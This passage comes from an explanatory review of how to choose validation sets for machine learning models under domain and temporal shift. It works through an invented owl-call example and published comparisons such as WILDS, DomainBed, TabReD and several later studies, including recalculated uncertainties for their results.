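For a fixed holdout, forest C is the natural choice because its share of calls matches the overall share. The group trains each of the 20 configurations once on the other four forests, which takes 20 fits. Leave-one-domain-out validation takes five fits per configuration, or 100, plus a final fit on all five forests, for a total of 101.

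| Plan (invented example) | Fits | Training clips while choosing | Training clips for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of clips held out (ID) | 20 | 4,000 from five forests | 4,000 from five forests |
| Forest C held out | 20 | 4,000 from four forests | 4,000 from four forests |
| Forest C held out, then a refit | 21 | 4,000 from four forests | 5,000 from five forests |
| Each forest held out in turn, then a refit | 101 | 3,600 to 4,400 from four forests | 5,000 from five forests |

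Holding out forest C removes the same number of clips from training as holding out a random 20%, but the model then trains on no clips from that forest, which has its own birds, trees and background noise.

For large networks, computing time may be the deciding factor. According to the WILDS documentation, one ERM run on the camera-trap photos takes about 7 hours on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. At that rate, 20 fits take 140 hours (about six days) and 101 fits take 707 hours (about 29 days). For the tumour slides, at 2 hours a run, the totals are 40 and 202 hours.

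As a compromise that needs fewer fits, the group could score all 20 configurations on C, keep the best five, and train only those with each of the other four forests held out. That takes 20 fits for the first round, 20 for the second and one for the final model, or 41 in all. But this would drop a configuration that did badly on C, even if it was the best on the other forests.

With a rotation, the group can also compare a configuration's average lead with the spread in scores between forests. If the lead is half a point but scores differ by ten points between forests, the lead may well be due to chance. The plain average gives each forest equal weight, so E's 30 calls count for as much as A's 420. That suits a group that wants to know how the model will do in the next forest. A group that wants the model to be right on as many clips as possible across similar forests could weight each forest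 by its number of clips.

### Refitting and the final test

After a fixed holdout, the group has a finished model and 1,000 labelled clips from C that it was not trained on. The group can then refit, training the chosen configuration again on all five forests. Refitting gives the model more data and a fifth forest, but it has two drawbacks.

Refitting on all five forests leaves none held out for early stopping, so the group has to fix the number of epochs in advance, for example at the median of the best epochs in the rotation. The refitted model also hasn't been scored on a new forest. The group has to assume that settings that worked well with four forests will also work well with five. That is usually plausible, but runs of the same configuration can differ greatly on new domains, as the tumour detector's did.

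After a rotation, the group could skip the refit and average the predictions of the five models it already has for the winning configuration. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, compared refitting and averaging for detecting faults in cooling machines, ventilation systems and power networks. Their domains were mostly types of fault, and they held out each type in turn. For most types, both options missed very few faults. In the eight cases with a significant difference, the averaged models missed fewer faults than the refitted ones.

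This is weaker evidence against refitting than it may seem, because averaging several models often improves predictions anyway. A fair comparison would be with an average of several refitted models, each given a similar share of computing time. Averaging would also require the group to run five networks on every new clip.

The last step is to evaluate the model on the test forest, once, after all other choices are final. This shows how well the model does in only one new forest. The group could use each of the six forests in turn as the test site and repeat the whole rotation each time, as Tan and colleagues did with their fault types, but this would take 6 × 101 = 606 fits. In either case, the group should describe how independent the test data are. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends stating whether they came from the same laboratory, instrument or batch as the training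 data.

### Splitting by time

Unlike forests and hospitals, periods have an order, so developers usually put the oldest labelled data in the training set, later data in the validation set and the latest in the test set. The validation score may then not reflect all of the drift, as with the satellite images in WILDS. This split also keeps the newest data from before the test period out of training, although they probably resemble the test data most.

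The developer first decides how far apart the periods should be. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* recommends that, where a process changes over time, the gap before the test data should match the time the model will run without an update. If the owl group plans to retrain its model every two years, it should test on clips from about two years after the last ones it used. The validation set should have a similar gap, since the best settings for next month may not be the best for two years ahead. But long gaps use up data, and many projects have only a few years of it.

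Many datasets lack the dates for such a split. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for tabular data, where each example is a row in a table. They judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had timestamps. They assembled eight datasets with timestamps, for tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times, and compared time-based splits of these with shuffled splits of the same size. The time-based splits gave lower and generally more variable scores, and they changed how the methods ranked. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period.

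*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models that predict a Canadian coast guard ship's fuel use. Two families of models swapped places in the ranking between random and chronological splits, and the tree-based ones did much worse on the later period than on their training data. The random split did not reveal this drop, since nearly every test record had close neighbours in time in the training set, and training and test scores were similar for all six models.

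The effect is not always large. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, the AUROC was about 0.014 higher on a random split than on the nearest future data. For a second starting date, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. The amount of training data may explain part of this, because the random split had 20% more than the time-based one in the first comparison and only 1% more in the second.

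A random test set can mislead, but a random validation set does not necessarily pick a worse model. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested this on the eight TabReD datasets. They kept the test period in the future and changed only how they divided the earlier data. Across 11 methods, a random division into training and validation sets gave models that were 2.17% better on average than TabReD's time-ordered division.

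To find out why, they tried several other splits with three of the methods:

- They moved the training data right up to the start of the test period and kept the validation and test sets the same. This improved performance by 1.62% on average, so fresh training data mattered most.
- They compared a validation period close to the training data with a more distant one, whose gap was nearer to the gap before the test. The more distant one gave models that were 0.59% better.
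- They used a validation period from before the training data instead of after it. This lowered performance by 0.91%, which was less than they had gained from fresher training data.

Based on these results, Cai and Ye built a backward split, which trains the model on the newest data and validates it on the oldest. This assumes that data changes about as much over a step into the past as over an equal step into the future. They checked the assumption with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the average feature vectors of two sets of examples under a chosen kernel (a function that measures how similar two examples are). Periods that were equally far apart in time tended to differ by similar amounts. The backward split did as well as the random one and beat the time-ordered split by 2.18% on average.

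Cai and Ye's detailed results show that most of the 1.62% average gain from fresher training data came from two of the eight datasets. Errors in predicting house prices fell by 5% to 14%, depending on the method, and scores for predicting which shoppers would redeem an offer rose by about 3%. On the other six datasets, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 0.4%. The two datasets that gained most are the smallest, and their examples are spread most unevenly over time. Cai and Ye found that the assumption behind the backward split fails on both.

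They prefer their split to a random one because its results are more stable. The standard deviation of the scores was 17% higher with the backward split than with the time-ordered split, and 154% higher with random splits. But the figure for random splits covers three different divisions of the data as well as 15 random seeds, while a fixed split varies only by seed. Some of the extra spread therefore comes from redrawing the split. A developer who draws it once would not see that spread, but the result would still depend on which split was drawn.

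Cai and Ye compared ways of splitting but did not do a final refit on the validation data. A refit would put the newest data into training, so it might remove much of the disadvantage of a time-ordered split. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) tested refitting in *Time to Split*, using recommender systems that predict the next item a user will choose. All their test data came from after a cut-off date. They built the validation set from earlier data in three ways, using the latest period before the cut-off, the complete histories of randomly chosen users, or each user's last item.

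Validation scores from the latest period predicted test performance best, by a small margin. Averaged over eight datasets, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.79 for the latest period, 0.75 for last items and 0.74 for random users, where 1 means an identical ranking. On one dataset, Amazon beauty product reviews, the latest period was the worst predictor of the three.

It also produced weaker models until Gusak and colleagues refitted them. They report figures for one type of model on two datasets, using a score based on how near the top of the list the model places the right item.

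| Dataset and validation set | Test score before refit | Test score after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty, latest period | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Amazon Beauty, random users | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Diginetica (online shopping), latest period | 0.149 | 0.160 |
| Diginetica, random users | 0.159 | 0.158 |

Refitting raised the score by 82% on the beauty reviews and by 7% on Diginetica. After the refit, the models chosen on the latest period were about as good as those chosen on random users. So refitting made up for the loss from withholding the newest data, but the better validation set gave no clear advantage. Refitting can also lower the score, as it did by 12% on Diginetica after validation on each user's last item.

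A developer who can refit therefore has less reason to abandon time-ordered validation than Cai and Ye's 2% suggests. Their backward split is more useful when refitting is impractical, for instance when the network needs early stopping and the right number of epochs changes with the data. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) adopts their split, repeats its comparisons with random splits, and notes that the field has no standard protocol.

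Developers can also rotate the validation period, as long as it always comes after the training data. With clips from five seasons, the owl group could train on the first season and validate on the second, then train on the first two and validate on the third, and so on. That makes four fits per configuration, or 81 fits in total including the final one, although the early fits have little data to learn from. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar scheme for predictions from linked database tables. It trains a model on data up to each of a series of dates and uses the interval that follows to pick the checkpoint. Performance generally declined over time, which is a reason to repeat the selection whenever new labels arrive.

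## Did WILDS choose better models this way?

Koh and colleagues checked whether their OOD validation sets led to better models than ID ones. On six of the ten datasets, they selected ERM models with each kind of validation set and compared the chosen models on the test domains. Later papers cite this comparison as evidence for validating on held-out hospitals, cameras or years. The table shows average scores on the test domains, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

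| Dataset and score | Tuned on ID validation | Tuned on OOD validation | Gain | Runs for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) | 1.2 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) | 4.5 | 10 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) | 0.9 | 3 |
| PovertyMap, lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) | 0 | 5 folds |
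| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 0 | 3 |
| Py150, accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) | 0 | 3 |

The OOD validation set led to a higher average on three datasets and the same average on the other three.

Koh and colleagues left four datasets out of the comparison. RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA have no ID validation set. Koh and colleagues give the same reason for leaving out GlobalWheat, although the WILDS package includes an ID validation set for it. CivilComments has only an ID validation set. The omission of RxRx1 is regrettable because its OOD validation set overrepresents a rare cell type, and ID selection might have done better there.

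### How certain the gains are

Koh and colleagues published standard deviations but no standard errors for the gains. The standard errors below are a new calculation from their figures, which treats all runs as independent. If $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two standard deviations and $n$ is the number of runs for each selection rule, the standard error of the gain is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{ID}}^2+s_{\text{OOD}}^2}{n}}.$$

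For Camelyon17, this is $\sqrt{(4.9^2+6.4^2)/10}\approx 2.5$ points. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for the true gain, which is wider when there are only three runs.

| Dataset | Gain | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 9.9 |
| iWildCam | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.5 to 3.9 |
| FMoW | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 2.5 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0.7 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
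| Py150 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

None of the three gains is clearly distinguishable from zero. It is mildly encouraging that all three are positive, but three independent results would all be positive by chance one time in eight even if there were no real effect. Elsewhere in the paper, Koh and colleagues give ERM a worst-region accuracy of 32.3% on FMoW instead of 32.8%, which would cut the gain there to 0.4 points.

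The null results also differ in strength. On Py150, the scores hardly varied between runs, so any real difference is probably very small. On Amazon, the data are compatible with a gain or a loss of almost two points. The second table omits PovertyMap because both selection rules were tested on the same five sets of countries, so their results are not independent.

The same problem could affect the other datasets. If Koh and colleagues used the same random seeds for both rules, or took two checkpoints from the same training run, the runs are paired and the real uncertainty may be smaller. The difference within each pair would show whether it is, but the paper gives only averages.

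The standard errors are too small in other ways. They cover variation between training runs but not between hospitals, because Camelyon17 has only one validation hospital and one test hospital. Koh and colleagues also appear to have searched for hyperparameters once and then repeated training with new seeds. A second search might have led to different settings.

### Losses on familiar domains

On all six datasets, the models tuned on OOD validation had lower average scores on the familiar domains. Most of the drops were small: 0.6 points on FMoW, 0.2 each on iWildCam and Py150, 0.1 on Amazon, and a fall in correlation from 0.65 to 0.62 on PovertyMap.

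On Camelyon17, accuracy at the familiar hospitals fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. This 5.5-point loss has a standard error of about 1.6, calculated as before, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the 4.5-point gain at the new hospital. The loss may be slightly overstated, because Koh and colleagues measured accuracy at the familiar hospitals on the ID validation set, which they had also used to pick the models that scored 98.7%.

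The gap between training hospitals and new hospitals narrowed from 32.9 to 22.9 points. More than half of that narrowing came from worse performance at the training hospitals, so a smaller gap is a poor measure of success. If developers want a detector only for new hospitals, they can ignore this loss. If the training hospitals will also use it, developers could keep two models and give those hospitals the one selected on ID data.

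### Two choices changed at once

Koh and colleagues changed the validation set for early stopping and for choosing hyperparameters at the same time, so their results cannot show which of the two mattered. To find out, they would have needed two more groups of models, one with the stopping point chosen on OOD data and the hyperparameters on ID data, and one the other way round.

If the stopping point accounts for most of the gain, a developer with finished training runs could avoid extra training by scoring the saved checkpoints on a held-out hospital. If the hyperparameters matter more, the developer has to use the held-out hospital throughout the hyperparameter search.

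There is some evidence that the stopping point alone can matter a great deal on Camelyon17. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) trained a classifier on image features from DINOv2, a pre-trained vision network. The loss on held-out images from the training hospitals fell until the eighth epoch, but the checkpoint from that epoch had only 53.1% accuracy at the test hospital, barely better than guessing. Oracle selection found a checkpoint with 73.2% accuracy.

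A better stopping rule could therefore gain up to 20 points. But the researchers did not use the fourth hospital, so they did not measure how much of that an OOD validation set would have recovered.

### How later papers describe the result

Koh and colleagues write that OOD validation gave "similar or slightly better" test performance than ID validation. In their discussion of Camelyon17 alone, they say simply that it gave better results.

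*Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2025) cites the same paper for a stronger claim, that splitting by metadata has "empirically been shown to encourage the selection of more generalisable hyperparameters". The direction is right, but the claim omits the three datasets with no gain and the uncertainty about the other three. The improvement may also have come from early stopping rather than the choice of hyperparameters. Napoli and White use the claim to motivate their own splitting method, which they test separately, so their results do not depend on it.

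*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is more careful, citing WILDS and DomainBed as suggesting that an OOD validation set "can be a useful signal" for choosing hyperparameters. Even this overstates the support from DomainBed, where selection on the training domains did better.

### A second comparison on iWildCam

Choi and colleagues also repeated the WILDS comparison on iWildCam, with a stronger network and a much larger search. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, by training it further on the camera-trap photos.

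The AutoFT method searches for the best mix of nine losses and penalties, along with the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. It tries 500 combinations, training a model with each for only ten steps and scoring it on the validation set. It then trains a full model with the best combination.

| Validation set for AutoFT | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, test cameras |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 52.3 | 35.8 |
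| OOD | 51.0 | 38.3 |

Performance rose by 2.5 points on the test cameras, about twice the gain in WILDS, and fell by 1.3 points on familiar cameras. The larger search may explain the larger gain, because the way a developer chooses among candidates matters more when the candidates differ more. Koh and colleagues chose from nine configurations and 12 epochs, all with the same kind of training loss. Choi and colleagues give no standard deviation for the models tuned on ID data, so the uncertainty of the gain is unknown.

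A small OOD validation set worked about as well as a large one. The test score was 37.2 with 200 photos from the WILDS validation cameras, 38.3 with 1,000 and 37.8 with 10,000.

AutoFT showed no such benefit on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. Choi and colleagues tested the models on two newer collections of similar photos, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Tuning on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos gave 95.1% accuracy. Tuning on four other sets, including two made up of other photos from the test collections, gave between 94.5% and 95.5%.

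### Scores since 2021

The WILDS comparison used networks that are now dated, and newer methods have much higher scores on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Many of them start from a pre-trained network such as CLIP:

- *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a smaller network beside it. The combined system adjusts to each new hospital or camera with the help of 16 unlabelled images from there.
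- *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller version of CLIP and penalises it for using features that were inactive in the original network.
- *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes experiments on WILDS, uses contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

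In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch and suppressed internal features that carry information about which hospital or camera an image came from.

| Source | Method | Camelyon17 test accuracy | iWildCam test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | ERM | 70.3 | 31.0 |
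| *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* | ERM, repeated | 65.2 | 30.4 |
| The same thesis | contrastive pre-training | 91.4 | 31.2 |
| Choi and colleagues | large CLIP, fine-tuned | – | 52.0 |
| *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* | large CLIP, adapted | 96.1 | 48.6 |
| Pei and colleagues | trained from scratch, best of four variants | 86.6 | 33.1 |
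| *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* | small CLIP, fine-tuned | – | 38.1 |

The best scores in the table are about 26 points above the original ERM result on Camelyon17 and 21 points above it on iWildCam. In WILDS, changing the validation set raised scores by at most 4.5 points on Camelyon17 and 1.2 on iWildCam. A developer still training from scratch would probably gain more from a pre-trained network than from a different validation set. It is also possible to use both, as Choi and colleagues did when they tuned their record-setting iWildCam model on the OOD validation cameras.

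The repeated ERM runs make the original Camelyon17 gain look less secure. Average test accuracy over the thesis's 20 runs was 65.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1 points either way. This is close to the 65.8% that Koh and colleagues got with ID validation, but 5.1 points below their result with OOD validation, so two estimates of the same baseline differ by more than the original 4.5-point gain. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks may explain some of the gap.

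Developers can also remove the cause of the shift. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), the researchers decided when to stop training by accuracy at the Camelyon17 hospitals the network had trained on. The network's average AUROC at a held-out hospital was 0.754. They then converted every image to the stain colours of a single training image, without using data from the held-out hospital. The average AUROC rose to 0.984, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 0.059 to 0.001. Because the runs now differed so little and scored so close to the maximum, validating on a held-out hospital could hardly have improved the choice of model.

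### Validation sets in recent papers

Researchers who use these datasets have not settled on one validation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) follows the WILDS practice on Camelyon17, tuning hyperparameters on the fourth hospital and then averaging ten runs. *Feature contamination* (2024) selects models similarly on iWildCam, but reports using the best OOD validation accuracy, whereas Koh and colleagues used macro F1.

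Others select models on data from the training hospitals, sometimes for a good reason. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) treats both held-out Camelyon17 hospitals as one target population, so neither could be used to choose the model. Its network, trained with plain ERM, was 96.6% accurate on the ID validation set, and 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the two held-out hospitals. Plain ERM with ID selection therefore did about as well in 2026 as it did in 2021.

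Some papers are hard to classify. Pei and colleagues do not say which validation set they used. *ExPLoRA* (2024), which adapts pre-trained networks with unlabelled images, reports iWildCam results on a validation set, so they are not comparable with the test scores above. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) validates on Camelyon17's fourth hospital but calls it an in-domain set, although the training data contain no slides from that hospital.

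These differences matter when a new method leads by only a few points. Choi and colleagues report a test score of 35.6 on iWildCam for FLYP, an earlier fine-tuning method. With the same CLIP network, AutoFT scored 38.3 with OOD validation but only 35.8 with ID validation, so nearly all of its lead over FLYP depended on using OOD validation.

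## What have other experiments found?

Validating on held-out domains has worked less well outside WILDS. It did worse than ID validation in DomainBed, and later comparisons have mostly found small differences, some favouring each method.

### DomainBed

For the published version of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks, using 14 training methods on seven image datasets. They used each domain in turn as the test domain. For every method and test domain, they drew 20 hyperparameter configurations at random and picked one with each of their three selection rules. They repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors reflect randomness in both the hyperparameter search and training.

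The table gives the accuracy of ERM on the test domains.

| Dataset | Domains | ID validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Difference | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colourings of handwritten digits | 51.5 | 36.7 | −14.8 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotations of handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | −0.3 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.5 | 77.2 | −0.3 | 77.6 |
| PACS | photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5 | 83.0 | −2.5 | 86.7 |
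| Office-Home | 4 styles of picture of everyday objects | 66.5 | 65.7 | −0.8 | 66.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 46.1 | 41.4 | −4.7 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles of picture | 40.9 | 40.6 | −0.3 | 41.3 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 63.2 | −3.4 | 68.7 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | | 69.1 | 67.6 | −1.5 | 70.5 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse on all seven datasets, but more than half of the average gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour predicts its label. The relationship between colour and label is the same in two of the three domains and reversed in the third.

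That design probably makes leave-one-domain-out validation unreliable. When the test domain is one of the two that agree, the training data consist of one ordinary domain and the reversed one. Each model trains on one of these and is validated on the other, where the relationship between colour and label is the opposite. A configuration that learns the colour scores terribly, while one that learns almost nothing scores about 50%, so validation may favour the one that learns almost nothing. Few real datasets contain a cue that reverses so neatly, so the average without Colored MNIST is a better guide to hospitals or cameras.

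The first version of the paper, from July 2020, has slightly different figures, which later papers sometimes quote. In that version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report averages of 67.0% for ID validation, 63.8% for leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% for the oracle. Colored MNIST accounts for even more of the gap between the first two, with 52.0% against 34.2%. Without it, their averages are 69.5% and 68.7%, a gap of 0.8 points.

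The gap on the other six datasets grew between the two versions mainly because the loss on TerraIncognita rose from 1.0 to 4.7 points. The published standard errors on that dataset are 1.8 and 1.4 points, so the 4.7-point loss is about twice its standard error. The loss on PACS barely changed, from 2.4 points in the first version to 2.5 in the published one.

In the published version, all 14 methods, including ERM, had a lower average with leave-one-domain-out validation, by between 2.1 and 5.0 points. On TerraIncognita, however, three of the 14 did better with it. The 14 results are not independent, because the methods share the same datasets and many can behave almost like ERM.

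Koh and colleagues attribute the disagreement between DomainBed and WILDS to their datasets, since WILDS has more domains and they differ less from each other. This explanation fits the wildlife photos, which come from 243 training cameras. It fits the tumour slides less well, because they come from three training hospitals and PACS also has three training styles, although hospitals do resemble each other more than photographs resemble sketches.

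DomainBed's final refit, which WILDS omits, may also matter, because the best settings for training on two styles of picture may not be the best for training on three.

### The cost of withholding a domain

Napoli and White ran a similar comparison with DomainBed's software on six datasets. Besides VLCS, PACS and TerraIncognita, they used the Camelyon17 tumour slides, underwater recordings of humpback whales from four locations, and SVIRO's computer-generated pictures of the rear seats of ten car models.

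They trained with CORAL on the whales, slides and cars, and with DANN on the other three. DANN is meant to learn features that do not reveal an example's domain, and it also uses unlabelled images from the test domain. They favoured combinations of dataset and method for which oracle selection beat a random split by a wide margin, because no selection rule can improve results where there is no room for improvement. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how often a better rule would help.

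Leave-one-domain-out validation gave an average accuracy of 75.6%, against 74.7% for a random split, and was ahead on five of the six datasets. The average gain of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 1.1 if the two results are independent, so it could easily be chance. Only PACS showed a clear difference, with accuracy rising from 80.3% to 83.7%. This is the opposite of the result in DomainBed, which used a different training method and a larger network.

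Napoli and White also measured what a developer loses by keeping a domain out of training. Holding out a domain changes both the validation score and the training data, so a simple comparison of test accuracy mixes the two effects. To isolate the effect of the training data, they trained models on each kind of training set and used oracle selection for all of them, so any difference had to come from training.

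| Dataset | Training domains left after holding one out | Random split | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle, all domains in training | Oracle, one domain withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 3 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| Humpback whales | 2 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| SVIRO | 8 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| VLCS | 2 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 73.8 |
| PACS | 2 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
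| TerraIncognita | 2 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 38.9 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 76.9 |

Withholding a domain lowered the average from 80.1% to 76.9%. This 3.2-point drop is much clearer than the 0.9-point gain, with a standard error of about 0.4. The loss was smallest on SVIRO, where eight car models remained in training, but accuracy there was already about 99%, so there was little room for a difference.

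These figures suggest that using a held-out domain did improve selection, even though the candidate models were worse. Models chosen on a held-out domain were 1.3 points below the oracle result for their training data, compared with 5.4 points for models chosen on a random split.

The 1.3-point figure is rough because the oracle is not a true upper limit. On PACS, leave-one-domain-out validation gave 83.7%, while the oracle gave 82.2% with the same training domains. This could be due to chance or to the rule that limits the oracle to the final checkpoint of each run.

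Napoli and White describe testing the selected model without refitting it on all the domains. A refit, which they did not test, might have recovered much of the lost 3.2 points. If the effects of training and selection add up, the advantage over a random split could then have been as large as four points instead of 0.9.

They suggest that the loss of training data may also explain why leave-one-domain-out validation did badly in DomainBed. This can be only part of the explanation, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define the method so that the final model is retrained on all training domains. Withholding a domain could therefore lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters, but it did not reduce the data used to train the final model.

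### A rule fixed in advance

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, refitted every chosen configuration on all the training domains. The first of two experiments used PACS and 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. The task for the reviews is to tell positive from negative.

For each test domain, Zaveri searched 100 configurations and repeated the search ten times. One version of the search used ID validation. The other held out each of the three training domains in turn and combined the average accuracy with the lowest. If $A_e(c)$ is the accuracy of configuration $c$ on held-out domain $e$, the score was

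$$J(c)=\frac12\cdot\frac13\sum_{e=1}^{3}A_e(c)+\frac12\min_e A_e(c).$$

The second term penalises a configuration that fails badly on one domain. Zaveri ran both versions with random search and with particle swarm optimisation, which moves later configurations towards the best ones found so far.

| Data and type of search | ID validation | Held-out score $J$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, particle swarm | 73.5 | 73.4 | −0.1 |
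| PACS, random search | 73.0 | 72.5 | −0.5 |
| Reviews, particle swarm | 83.1 | 82.7 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, random search | 82.9 | 82.5 | −0.4 |

These figures are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight. With the particle swarm, the 95% interval for the difference on PACS runs from −1.03 to +0.83 points, so a modest gain or loss is possible. On the reviews it runs from −0.65 to −0.05, a small loss, and the held-out version did worse in nine of the ten repetitions even though it trained three models per configuration instead of one.

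Zaveri then gave the average three quarters of the weight and the minimum one quarter. With the particle swarm, this weighting scored 0.3 points above ID validation on PACS, a difference well within the uncertainty, and 0.4 points below it on the reviews.

A researcher who keeps adjusting a selection rule on the same datasets will eventually find one that looks good on them. For the second experiment, Zaveri therefore designed a rule using VLCS and Office-Home and finalized it before training any models on TerraIncognita or SVIRO. All selection rules chose from the same 64 configurations.

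Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 configurations on the two design datasets. ID validation picked a configuration that was on average 0.9 points below the best one. With the plain leave-one-domain-out average, the gap was 2.1 points. Subtracting the standard deviation between held-out domains from that average reduced the gap to 1.2 points, still larger than with ID validation.

The fixed rule combined the two approaches. It kept the 16 configurations with the best ID scores and took the one with the highest value of

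$$R(c)=\bar A(c)-\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(A_e(c)-\bar A(c)\big)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains and $\bar A(c)$ is the average accuracy over them when each is held out. A configuration gets a high score if it does well on the held-out domains and about equally well on all of them. Zaveri averaged the scores over three random seeds to reduce noise.

The test covered 14 new domains: four camera locations in TerraIncognita and ten car models in SVIRO. Compared with ID validation, the rule scored 0.44 points higher on TerraIncognita and 0.25 points lower on SVIRO. It scored higher on five of the domains and lower on nine. The average gain was 0.097 points when the two datasets were weighted equally, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. When the 14 domains were weighted equally, the average was a loss of 0.05 points.

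Individual results varied far more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model. Much of this variation may be training noise. Zaveri trained each chosen configuration with five seeds, and on 11 of the 14 domains, which of the two configurations did better depended on the seed.

In all 14 cases, the chosen configuration had a higher $R$ than the one picked by ID validation, but it did better on the test domain in only five. ID validation took 2,688 training runs across the 14 domains, and the held-out scores took another 4,896.

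Zaveri later compared nine variants of the rule, including the original, on all four datasets. None met the standards Zaveri had set for further testing. Choosing the best variant on three datasets and applying it to the fourth lost an average of 0.4 points, so a rule that did well on some datasets was not a safe choice for another.

This is good evidence against expecting a large, reliable gain from these particular rules. Held-out domains may still help, since the interval includes a gain of almost one point. The fixed rule chose only from the 16 configurations that ID validation ranked highest, so the experiment tested adding held-out scores to ID validation, not replacing it. All the image models used ResNet-18, a small pre-trained network, and Zaveri trained only its last part, for 200 steps.

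### Hospital records and chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ID validation with a single fixed validation site, as in WILDS. They used two sources of data:

- **Intensive care records.** The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether a patient would die in hospital. The 30,680 patients came from hospitals across the United States. Three regions served for training and the South for testing. Hospitals with no recorded region made up the validation set.
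- **Chest X-rays.** The models trained on two American collections, with a third American collection for validation and one from outside the United States for testing. One version of the task covered eight findings and the other only pneumonia.

For each task and training method, Zhang and colleagues tried ten configurations, used each kind of validation set to choose one, and repeated the procedure five times. The training sites were the same for both kinds of validation set. The table shows ERM's average AUROC at the test site, with the standard deviation in brackets.

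| Task | ID validation | Validation site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 (0.015) | 0.871 (0.020) | −0.008 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.845 (0.014) | −0.017 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) | −0.021 |

The validation site led to slightly worse models on all three tasks. Only the difference for the eight X-ray findings is more than twice its standard error, again treating the runs as independent. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven other training methods. Across all eight methods and three tasks, the validation site gave a lower average in 19 of 24 comparisons, though all the comparisons use the same few sites.

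A better selection rule could have improved results little for the intensive care patients. A model trained on patients from the South scored 0.852 there, no better than ERM models trained on the other regions. The validation set was also small, with 1,846 patients, of whom about 234 died. On the X-ray data, models trained at other sites did score lower than training at the test site, which gave 0.894 for the eight findings.

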